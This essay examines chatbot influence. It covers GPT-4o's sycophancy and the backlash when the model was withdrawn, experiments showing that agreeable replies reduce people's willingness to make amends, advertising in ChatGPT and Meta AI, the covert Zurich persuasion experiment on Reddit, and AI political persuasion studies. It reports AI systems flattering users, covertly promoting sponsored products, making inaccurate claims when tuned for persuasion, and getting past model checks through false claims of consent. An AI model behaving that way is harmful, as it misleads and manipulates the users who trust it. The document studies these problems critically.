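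Some outsiders had little patience with users' attachment to GPT-4o. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), a blog post, calls the model's manner "transparently phony" and says of the people mourning it, "These people need help". It does sympathize with a customer who had used different models for different jobs and lost them all overnight. But wanting a reliable confidant is similar to wanting a reliable tool when someone has arranged part of their life around either.

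Clinicians and reporters described serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company had "inadvertently" destabilized some users' minds, and that Altman was receiving strange emails about wonderful conversations with ChatGPT in March, before the bad update. A commentator in Psychiatric Times (2025) welcomed OpenAI's admission that its chatbot could harm psychiatric patients, but doubted the company's sincerity. In August 2025, news outlets reported a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. A family in that position may see the chatbot's warmth as the reason nobody else heard about the problem in time.

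These accounts can all be true. Few people harmed by GPT-4o would join a campaign to keep it, and few people it helped appear in lawsuits or clinics, though some may have been both helped and harmed. In Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credits GPT-4o's warmth with helping them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". A psychiatrist could believe this user and still worry about the next person who turns to GPT-4o for the same kind of help.

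### Experiments on agreeable chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, approve of what users have done or plan to do. It reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human replies affirmed the person 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher, or about 87%. Both rates exclude replies that took no clear side.

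They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

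Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested what such replies do to people. In each, some participants got a reply or a chatbot that endorsed their side of a dispute, and others got one that disapproved. The table gives the difference between the two groups, in points on a seven-point scale:

| What participants did | People | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
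| Imagined a dispute and read a reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined a dispute and read a reply that they believed came from a person or from an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but still clear. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. Participants still rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable chatbots more and were more inclined to use them again. They often described these chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

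The experiments had no neutral comparison because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much the agreeable chatbot made people stubborn and how much the critical one made them sorry. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had judged the character the participant played to be at fault, but nobody knew who was at fault in the real ones, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologize for. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote that they did not aim to define ideal behaviour for a model, which would vary between people and cultures.

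In the first experiment, warm wording made no significant difference to people's judgements of who was right or to their willingness to make amends. The harm came from the model's agreement, whether its tone was neutral or friendly. If that holds more widely, it is awkward for both sides of the GPT-4o dispute, because OpenAI could leave users much of the warmth as long as the model was willing to disagree with them. But reading one friendly reply is very different from months of nightly conversation, and in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots had downsides of their own.

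Agreeableness also doesn't affect every kind of belief. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain took part in a study of opinions about feminism, most of them by talking aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model shifted opinions towards whichever position the researchers had assigned it. It was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, but sycophancy was associated only with how people felt about the conversation, not with how far their opinions moved. There were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison, so this is weak evidence that flattery has no effect on opinions. It is better evidence that a pleasant conversation can change someone's mind without the pleasantness being the cause. Frantzi and colleagues warn that users' satisfaction may mask the influence.

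Newer models are sometimes sycophantic too, particularly on personal subjects. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for guidance. The company reported finding it in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Willison quotes from May 2026.

### If users like it, is it legitimate?

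The simplest defence of GPT-4o's manner is that its users were adults who liked it. Companies can easily measure what users like through ratings, return visits and subscriptions. If being liked were enough to make a channel legitimate, users would in effect decide which channels are acceptable, with no need for argument.

Ratings aren't reliable enough to establish whether a chatbot's influence is legitimate. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to skip his sister's wedding, and it tells him that he did what was right for him. The reply makes him surer that he was right, so he finds it perceptive and presses thumbs-up. His rating partly reflects the influence it is supposed to measure. If the chatbot had told him to call her, he might have pressed thumbs-down that evening and been grateful a month later.

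*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in work by Sharma and colleagues. Users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them to false beliefs, or to actions against their own values, than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant.

A high rating alone is poor evidence of whether agreeable replies are legitimate, because the replies can change the standards by which users judge them. That change doesn't show that they are illegitimate, since a good teacher also changes the standards by which students judge the teaching, and the students' gratitude is no worse for that.

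The campaign for GPT-4o is better evidence than a thumbs-up. Its supporters had tried the replacement, many had months to think, and OpenAI had published its criticisms of the model. They gave reasons that other people could assess, unlike the participants who called a chatbot "fair" because it took their side. Still, the campaigners were a small, self-selected group who could speak only for themselves. The man's sister doesn't get to rate the reply that pleased him. If he doesn't apologize, the reply harms her too, and his approval can't settle whether that is fair to her.

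Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Protecting the sister is not paternalistic, but much of the case against GPT-4o was, and that part needs its own defence. Altman took on some of that defence in an August 2025 post, reported in Geekflare's *Sam Altman Talks About AI as ‘Life Coach’*. He said that OpenAI would treat adults like adults, which would sometimes include pushing back to make sure they were getting what they really wanted. That is hard to reconcile with the later Model Spec, which warns against treating a predicted decision as a real one.

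One possible defence of the withdrawal is that users were mistaken about what they were getting. People who think a flatterer is objective have not chosen flattery. But the usual remedy for a mistake is information, and OpenAI could have told users how often the model sided with people who were in the wrong. It is uncertain whether this would have helped. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less but were just as affected by it. However, nobody told them that the reply came from a system inclined to agree with everyone, which would have been a more useful warning.

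The danger to a minority is a stronger reason. If agreement reinforces some people's delusions and the company can't reliably identify them, it may be right to make the model less agreeable for everybody. But then the company should explain to the majority what they lose and why a narrower measure wouldn't work. Restrictions that protect children need less justification, so New York's ban on flattering minors is easier to defend than a similar rule for adults. Switching models in sensitive conversations was a narrower measure, but it overrode users' explicit choice of model when they had most reason to care about it.

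OpenAI could also say that it forbade nothing and only stopped offering a product. That is fair, since no company has to run an old model forever, and programmers could still use a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the argument is less persuasive from the company that had encouraged people to rely on the model. Users could not take it to a competitor, and one said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Willison mentions Professor Casey Fiesler's related worry that, although more caution about life advice may be right, losing that advice without warning could hurt someone who already relies on it.

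The hardest objection to the campaigners is that GPT-4o had shaped their wish to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, making the attachment itself a safety concern. This may well be true of some campaigners, but it is unfair as a general answer because no user could refute it. Any request to bring the model back would count as more evidence of its influence, and the same argument would discredit a wish to keep a human friend.

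The objection should be testable. Philosophers disagree about when approval on reflection is free enough to count, but time away from the model would at least weaken its influence on users. Former users have now spent almost ten months with other models. If most of them no longer want GPT-4o back, that would support OpenAI's view of their attachment, although they might just have got used to the loss. If many still want it back and can say what it did for them, it would be much harder to dismiss their view as a product of the model's influence.

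## Advertising and remembered confidences in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, four days before it withdrew GPT-4o. By late October the ads had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026).

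Most advertising relies on guesses about what people want. Advertising in a chatbot can rely less on guesses, because people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend, and the chatbot may store what they said for months.

### A man who can't sleep

Suppose Martin tells a chatbot that he has slept about four hours a night since his divorce. The chatbot stores this, and the company that runs it could use the information in several ways.

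The chatbot could give Martin better advice. When he asks how to plan a nine-hour drive, it might suggest stopping overnight because he is short of sleep. This personalization is hard to object to, since Martin is the one who benefits.

The chatbot could also use Martin's insomnia to rank products. If he asks about mattresses, it can start with the ones that suit poor sleepers. But if a manufacturer has paid for the top place, mentioning his insomnia makes the recommendation more convincing without making it better, which is at least close to exploitation.

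Timing an offer for a bad night is a clearer case, because it uses very precise personalization to exploit the user. At 3.40 one morning, Martin opens the app for the third time since midnight and sees a discounted sleep supplement. The system shows him the offer then because tired people buy more. He could have bought it at lunchtime, when he would have been more likely to check whether it works.

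A soothing tone is the hardest use to judge, because Martin couldn't tell whether it was meant to sell him something. A gentle reply may be what he needs at that hour, and a chatbot with nothing to sell might write one. But a chatbot trained to raise sales might write the same reply because it makes sleepless people more willing to buy a £90 blanket.

One test is to ask what the system would have done if nobody had paid. If it would have ranked the mattresses differently, made the offer at another hour or replied in another tone, the seller was gaining from Martin's insomnia. The company could check this by running the system without the payments, but Martin can't. The test also misses some exploitation, since a company could use his sleeplessness to keep him talking even with no advertiser involved.

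These are the likely verdicts:

| Use of the insomnia | Company | Martin | Advertiser | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better advice | Good service | Welcome | No objection | Fine if the company protects the data |
| Ranking products | Fine if paid places carry a label | Welcome unless payment changes the order | Wants a high place | Wants labels and, in Europe, consent to use health data |
| Offer on a bad night | Would disown it, but might not notice it | Would object if he knew the reason for the timing | Wants the sale and may never learn the reason for it | Probably unfair, but hard to prove without the system's records |
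| Soothing tone that sells | Good service | Likes the tone, would resent the motive | Would pay for it if it worked | Has few rules about tone |

An advertiser can profit from Martin's bad nights without knowing about them. ChatGPT's advertisers bid in an auction and can pay by the view or by the click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). A system trained to predict clicks could come to predict that sleepless people will click on ads at night, even if nobody planned this. OpenAI doesn't list the time of day among the signals it uses to select ads, but it does use the hours when people are typically active to estimate whether they are under 18.

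Martin might not have to mention his insomnia. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then used a language model to predict their answers to a questionnaire about personal values. The predictions were moderately accurate, and 13 of the 20 came away convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or misdirect them. A soothing sales pitch from a chatbot would be an example.

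### What OpenAI allows

ChatGPT shows ads on its Free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, but not to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. Each ad is labeled and appears below a reply. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers cannot alter the replies or see anyone's conversations, and they receive only totals such as the number of clicks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model reads the conversation and selects candidate ads, separately from the system that writes the replies.

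OpenAI has narrowed its protection for conversations about health. In February, it promised that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). In April, it stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations that seek medical, legal or financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). The 20 November version of the policies excludes ads from conversations about a "sensitive health condition" and about emotional vulnerability such as grief or loneliness, but a passing reference doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation.

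So a long talk about Martin's sleepless nights since the divorce should carry no ads. If he asks for help choosing a mattress and mentions that he sleeps badly, that conversation might carry one. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses a mattress as its example of an ordinary conversation with an ad beside it. The ad could even be for a supplement, since OpenAI may permit ads for supplements that major retailers widely sell if the ads make no medical claims. OpenAI bans ads for health products that prey on distress.

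The rule also covers the health of a user's relatives and close friends. If Martin's sister asks how to help him with his insomnia, she should see no ads, just as if the insomnia were her own. This is one of the few company rules that protect affected people who have never used the app.

OpenAI's rules about memory are less clear. Suppose Martin discusses his insomnia on Monday, sees no ads, and asks about curtains on Thursday. If personalization is on, OpenAI can use his past chats and memory to help choose Thursday's ad. OpenAI promises not to place ads near health conversations or give health information to advertisers. But it doesn't make clear in its help page or ad policies whether its own system may use a memory from a health conversation to choose an ad in an ordinary one.

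On Thursday the chatbot may remember Monday's conversation and recommend blackout lining because Martin sleeps badly. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" among the things that can inform personalized ads, so his insomnia could also influence the ad indirectly, through the reply, even if the ad system had no direct access to the memory.

### Meta and Anthropic

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use what people discuss with Meta AI to help select the ads, posts and videos they see on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might then see ads for boots. They would have little chance of connecting an ad in their Instagram feed with a conversation from the night before.

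Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other topics to show people ads. As worded, that exclusion doesn't cover recommended posts and videos. The limits of "health" are also unclear, since insomnia presumably counts but a question about coffee or night shifts might not. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that companies would use their questions about reproductive health for targeted ads. The paper also raises the problem of how Meta will enforce the exclusion.

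Google has a more specific rule for its ordinary advertising. Google's *Health in personalized advertising* includes sleep apnoea machines among its examples of sensitive products. Sellers of these machines can't target lists of people they have compiled themselves, such as a list of people who sleep badly, but they can use audiences that Google has defined.

Anthropic allows no ads in conversations with Claude, no sponsored links beside them, and no product placements that users didn't ask for. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a person who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also consider whether it could make a sale. Anthropic also objects to ads that are separate from the replies, because they reward a company for keeping people talking and because advertising incentives tend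 to expand once a company depends on them.

OpenAI replies that it doesn't optimize for time spent and puts user trust ahead of revenue. But by the end of August its ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the company expects to accept more kinds of ads. Keeping the ad system separate from the chatbot doesn't prevent advertising from influencing it indirectly, through managers who need the ad revenue and also decide how to train the model.

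Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it relies on revenue from subscriptions and business contracts. Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* mentions Super Bowl commercials in which OpenAI's competitors presented advertising as a threat to chatbots' integrity. Anthropic has not ruled out changing course, and has promised only to be open about its reasons if it does.

### Switches and defaults

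Personalization was on by default when ChatGPT ads began in the United States, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026). OpenAI's help page doesn't state the default, but its picture of the settings shows personalized ads and the use of past chats both switched on. In Europe, personalization requires consent, according to O'Sullivan's *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (2026).

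| Service | If the user does nothing | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go in the US | Ads, apparently personalized | Turn off personalization, or only the use of past chats and memory |
| ChatGPT Free and Go in the EU | Ads that match the current conversation | Agree to personalization where OpenAI offers it |
| Meta AI in most regions | Conversations help choose ads | Adjust ad preferences, or stop using Meta AI |
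| Claude | No ads | Nothing to switch off |

People on ChatGPT's Free plan can also remove ads if they accept fewer messages and lose access to some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers don't have this option and must pay for a higher plan or return to the free one to remove ads. Meta offers its users no comparable choice. Fortune (2025) reported that they could keep their conversations from influencing ads only by not using Meta AI at all. The change Meta announced excluded users in the EU, Britain and South Korea.

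Turning off personalization in ChatGPT also does less than Martin might expect, because ads are still chosen based on the current conversation. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) found a similar problem with searches. With personalized ads turned off on a test phone, searches for apps related to health, sexuality and religion still returned an ad on the sensitive subject as the first result. A setting that covers only people's history does little to protect them when the revealing information is what they just typed.

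### When the chatbot itself does the selling

OpenAI and Anthropic promise to keep advertisers out of the replies in their own chatbots. A shop that builds a chatbot on one of their models may not have made that promise. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* shows what this could mean for customers. In its experiment, participants chose an e-book from a selection in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

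| How the study promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and tried to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot argued openly for the sponsored books but the site had no labels, only 22.3% of people reported any bias. Labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score, which is the share of books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Sponsored choices also fell, but the drop was too small to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a modest effect. More than half the people who had a warning still picked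 a sponsored book.

Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the five models, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports no significant differences between them. Anthropic has pledged to keep ads out of its own product, but Claude will apparently promote products for other companies when instructed to.

The researchers also offered people a dollar in place of their book, told them which books were sponsored, and then let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group where the chatbot had argued for the sponsored books, and by 1.2 points in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so the labels had probably not given them the information they wanted. Most people who kept their book the first time kept it again. A company could call that endorsement, though people had little at stake in choosing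 an e-book.

A fuller disclosure seems to work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards its position on a 100-point scale. A label identifying the chatbot as AI made almost no difference, because nearly everyone already knew. But when a card quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. People also rated the chatbot as colder and the campaign's methods as less acceptable.

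The two experiments covered different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive. But while Martin can learn from "Sponsored" that somebody paid to promote a blanket, he would know what to watch for in the conversation if the label read "The seller told this chatbot to mention your insomnia."

Users can sometimes defend themselves against sponsored recommendations. An earlier test found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their operator gently steered them towards it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short prompts that users could add. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. But users have to suspect the chatbot before they think of testing it.

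OpenAI reported in March that, with ads kept outside the replies, its measures of consumer trust had not changed and few people dismissed the ads. This is compatible with the experiments, which tested chatbots that promoted products in their replies. It is also weak evidence of approval, since people ignore many ads without dismissing them.

### Contextual integrity

Much of the objection to the 3.40 offer is that Martin mentioned his insomnia to get help. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, that gives weight to such objections. It holds that privacy requires information to flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, but doesn't require secrecy. Each norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes.

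When a patient tells a doctor about insomnia in confidence, the doctor may pass this on to a sleep specialist. If the doctor sells it to a mattress company, both the recipient and the terms of the transfer are wrong. Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow of information may be justified, even if it departs from custom, when it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did.

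Four workshop participants reasoned similarly when they examined an imaginary ad-supported chatbot for *Queering the Audits* (2026). They objected that the chatbot would use what people had disclosed "under an assumption of confidentiality", such as coming out or a mental health crisis, to nudge them into buying things.

Information that passes from ChatGPT to OpenAI's ad system goes from a service that advises Martin to one that sells to him. OpenAI could answer that the information never leaves the company he gave it to. But a hospital would break the norms of medicine if its clinic passed patients' notes to its gift shop, even though one organization runs both.

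Contextual integrity is harder to apply to the soothing tone, because the same chatbot hears about the insomnia and sells the blanket. The problem is how the chatbot uses the information, which doesn't pass to anyone else. The theory would cover this case only if it applied to channels of influence as well as flows of information, and included a test of whether using a channel for a given purpose fits the norms of the setting.

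People already hold norms like these. A doctor may frighten a patient about smoking, but not to sell treatment at a clinic the doctor owns. A friend may use guilt in ways that a bank may not. The extended theory would also cover tricks that need no personal information, such as a false deadline, and would explain why the same gentle words seem fine from a nurse but suspicious from a blanket seller.

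However, it depends on having norms to apply. Doctors have had centuries to develop theirs, and professional bodies enforce them. A chatbot resembles a doctor, a friend, a search engine, a shop and a diary, which all have different norms. Companies pick the comparison that suits them. Anthropic compares Claude to a trusted adviser and a notebook, where ads would seem out of place. Meta compares chatting about hiking with posting a video about hiking, although people usually post videos for others to see.

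An alternative is to ask users. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people from April 2025. More than half expected ads in chatbots' replies within a year, but only 4.2% considered such ads acceptable and 64.6% considered them unacceptable. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates the difference between expecting ads and accepting them. If a regulator treated whatever people expect as legitimate, a company could make almost any ad legitimate by running it until people expected it.

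Nissenbaum's appeal to the purposes of a setting avoids that problem, but it requires someone to say what a chatbot is for. So far, the companies have mostly done this. Legislatures can too, and New York's twelve-hour limit on using personal disclosures is one attempt.

### Can consent settle it?

If Martin could decide for himself how his information is used, shared norms might seem unnecessary, and OpenAI's switches give him some of that control. He can let ChatGPT remember his insomnia to get better advice while keeping its memory out of the ads, which is a sensible distinction. But the switches sort information by its source, such as past chats or earlier ads, rather than by its use, so he can't accept ads for mattresses that suit poor sleepers while refusing offers timed for his bad nights.

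Consent also requires understanding. The book buyers who saw a warning changed their minds afterwards about as often as those who saw none, so the notice they agreed to, "some products are sponsored", gave them little idea of what would happen. Longer notices don't solve this. Nissenbaum describes a "transparency paradox", in which a notice short enough to read leaves out the important details, and one that includes them is too long for most people to read.

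ChatGPT offers a free version without ads, so the workshop participants' view that users of an ad-supported chatbot would give up personal information "without meaningful choice" seems too strong in its case. But people who can't afford a higher plan get fewer messages if they refuse ads, while wealthier people can pay to avoid both the ads and the limits.

For most people, whether personalized ads are on by default probably matters more than whether they can be turned off. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that many more workers joined an American company's pension plan after it began enrolling them automatically, though they were free to opt out. If personalized ads are on by default, a company can't treat people who leave them on as having agreed to them. Having them off by default would give the company better evidence of consent, because people would have to turn them on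 themselves.

Even if personalized offers are off by default, Martin may agree to them at noon, when he is rested and curious, and receive one at 3.40, when he is neither. A switch for quiet hours would help. The company could also ask him directly whether it may show him offers when he is too tired to judge them. Hardly anyone would agree to that, and the offer would lose much of its force with anyone who remembered the question. Users would still accept having mattresses ranked for a poor sleeper if the company described it just as plainly, so consent can reasonably settle whether to allow that use. A regulator would do better to ban offers timed to reach people when they are tired than to require a switch for them.

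## Covert debaters on Reddit and open persuasion of voters

People on r/changemyview, a forum on the discussion site Reddit, ask others to change their minds, unlike most people who talk to a shop's chatbot. A member posts an opinion, strangers argue against it, and the member awards a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. In one discussion, a member wrote that schools should pay more to teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. Someone earned a delta by replying that this would cause resentment between colleagues and teach children which subjects adults value.

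Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, which had almost four million members. Members had come to the forum to have their minds changed, so the dispute that followed was mostly about disclosure and consent.

### Sixteen drafts for every reply

The researchers describe their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

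- **Generic:** the language model saw only the post.
- **Personalized:** another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- **Community style:** the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The software wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. One of the researchers' accounts then posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. A researcher read each reply before it was posted to check that it was not harmful.

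| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% |
| Community-style AI | 9.0% |
| Ordinary members | 2.7% |

The AI figures cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers replied to and exclude those that later disappeared from the forum. The ordinary members are not a proper control group, because nobody assigned them to posts at random and some presumably reply in haste. But the personalized replies also did better than 98% of the forum's "experts", who had each earned at least 30 deltas.

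The personalized replies beat the generic ones by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance with so few posts. The researchers could probably have changed just as many minds without profiling people, the most intrusive part of their method.

Some of the accounts posed as invented people: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers do not report in their draft whether replies from these accounts did better than the others. Although nobody had asked Reddit users for consent, the researchers told the language models that the users had "provided informed consent", as PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports. Rules that rely on a model to judge whether a request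 is acceptable are easy to get round if the model cannot check what the requester tells it.

### Who objected, and to what

Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the forum forbids undisclosed AI comments and that its moderators would have refused permission for the study. The researchers admitted breaking the rule and apologized, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. They also considered the forum an ethical setting because people go there for arguments against their own views.

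The moderators objected that the Zurich researchers had not asked permission and were "actively manipulating members" when they could have observed them. One moderator added that false statements such as "I am a black man" broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. The moderators did not object to research itself. They had helped with several earlier studies, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone.

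Their announcement drew about 1,500 comments, many of them about trust. A research director at Cornell University asked whether people would keep using the forum if they couldn't tell whether they were arguing with bots. In a statement carried by the AI Incident Database, researchers said the experiment wronged the users, the marginalized groups the AI impersonated, the forum as a community, and other scientists, who depend on public trust.

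A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Swissinfo, it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the rules. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* explains that this advice was not binding. After the review, the researchers changed the plan and went beyond the values-based arguments the committee had approved, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*.

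When the moderators complained, the university gave the study's leader a formal warning but refused to block publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks, including trauma, "minimal". Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Retraction Watch later reported that the committee was moving to a stricter review process. The moderators got what they had asked for, though it's unclear how much Reddit's lawyers influenced the outcome.

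### What the members had agreed to

Anyone who posts on r/changemyview agrees to hear arguments, but that agreement doesn't cover invented evidence. When someone writes "I am a survivor, and I disagree with you", readers take this as testimony about what survivors can think. If the survivor doesn't exist, the testimony is false, whether an AI or a person wrote it.

Undisclosed AI authorship is harder to judge when the argument is honest. One reader of Retraction Watch asked why it mattered who wrote the words if they had the effect, especially on a site where everybody uses a pseudonym. Some evidence supports this reader's point. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read policy messages labeled as written by either AI or a human expert. Most people believed the labels,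 but the labels had no effect on how much the messages persuaded them.

If the same is true on Reddit, the members would have awarded about as many deltas had they known, but they could have chosen not to reply. Many of them come to argue with other people, and they lose something if they spend half an hour answering a program they took for a person, however good its arguments are. Disclosure is worth having even if it changes nobody's opinion, because it lets people choose whom to talk to.

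Researchers sometimes study people without their consent. An interview in Horizons sets out the usual conditions: the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would answer the question, the knowledge gained justifies going without consent, and the researchers explain the study afterwards and let people withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs the consent of whoever runs it, which the Zurich team never sought.

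The researchers probably also had other methods available. Another reader of Retraction Watch, borrowing from the ethicist Sissela Bok, pointed out that people can consent to a type of secret without learning the secret, as citizens do with war plans. The researchers could have asked members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. The reader expected members to refuse, but thought that was no excuse for not asking. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, later ran a covert experiment on volunteers who had agreed that they might see persuasive information. Unlike the people on Reddit, however, these volunteers knew they were in a study.

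### What makes a chatbot persuasive about politics

In the largest trials, volunteers have talked with chatbots that argued plainly for one side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Told only to be as persuasive as it could, a model moved people by 8.3 points on average compared with a control group. The researchers then tried to increase this:

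| Change to the model | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving it information about the person | 0.4 |

Choosing among drafts, much as the Zurich researchers did, made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, was one of the subtler techniques that did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

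The small effect of personal information matches the Reddit results and Argyle et al. (2025), who found that tailored messages had little advantage over a single generic one. They also found little benefit from letting people talk with the AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, however, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

Instructions to use facts and evidence could make the models' claims less accurate. Across all the trials, 81% of claims were accurate, but for a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, the share was 62% under those instructions and 78% under others. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate.

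When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that people weren't persuaded because of the errors. A system tuned for persuasion may therefore become less truthful without anyone wanting it to.

### Chatbots against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled people, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion* did not do. The study included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Its 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

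| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

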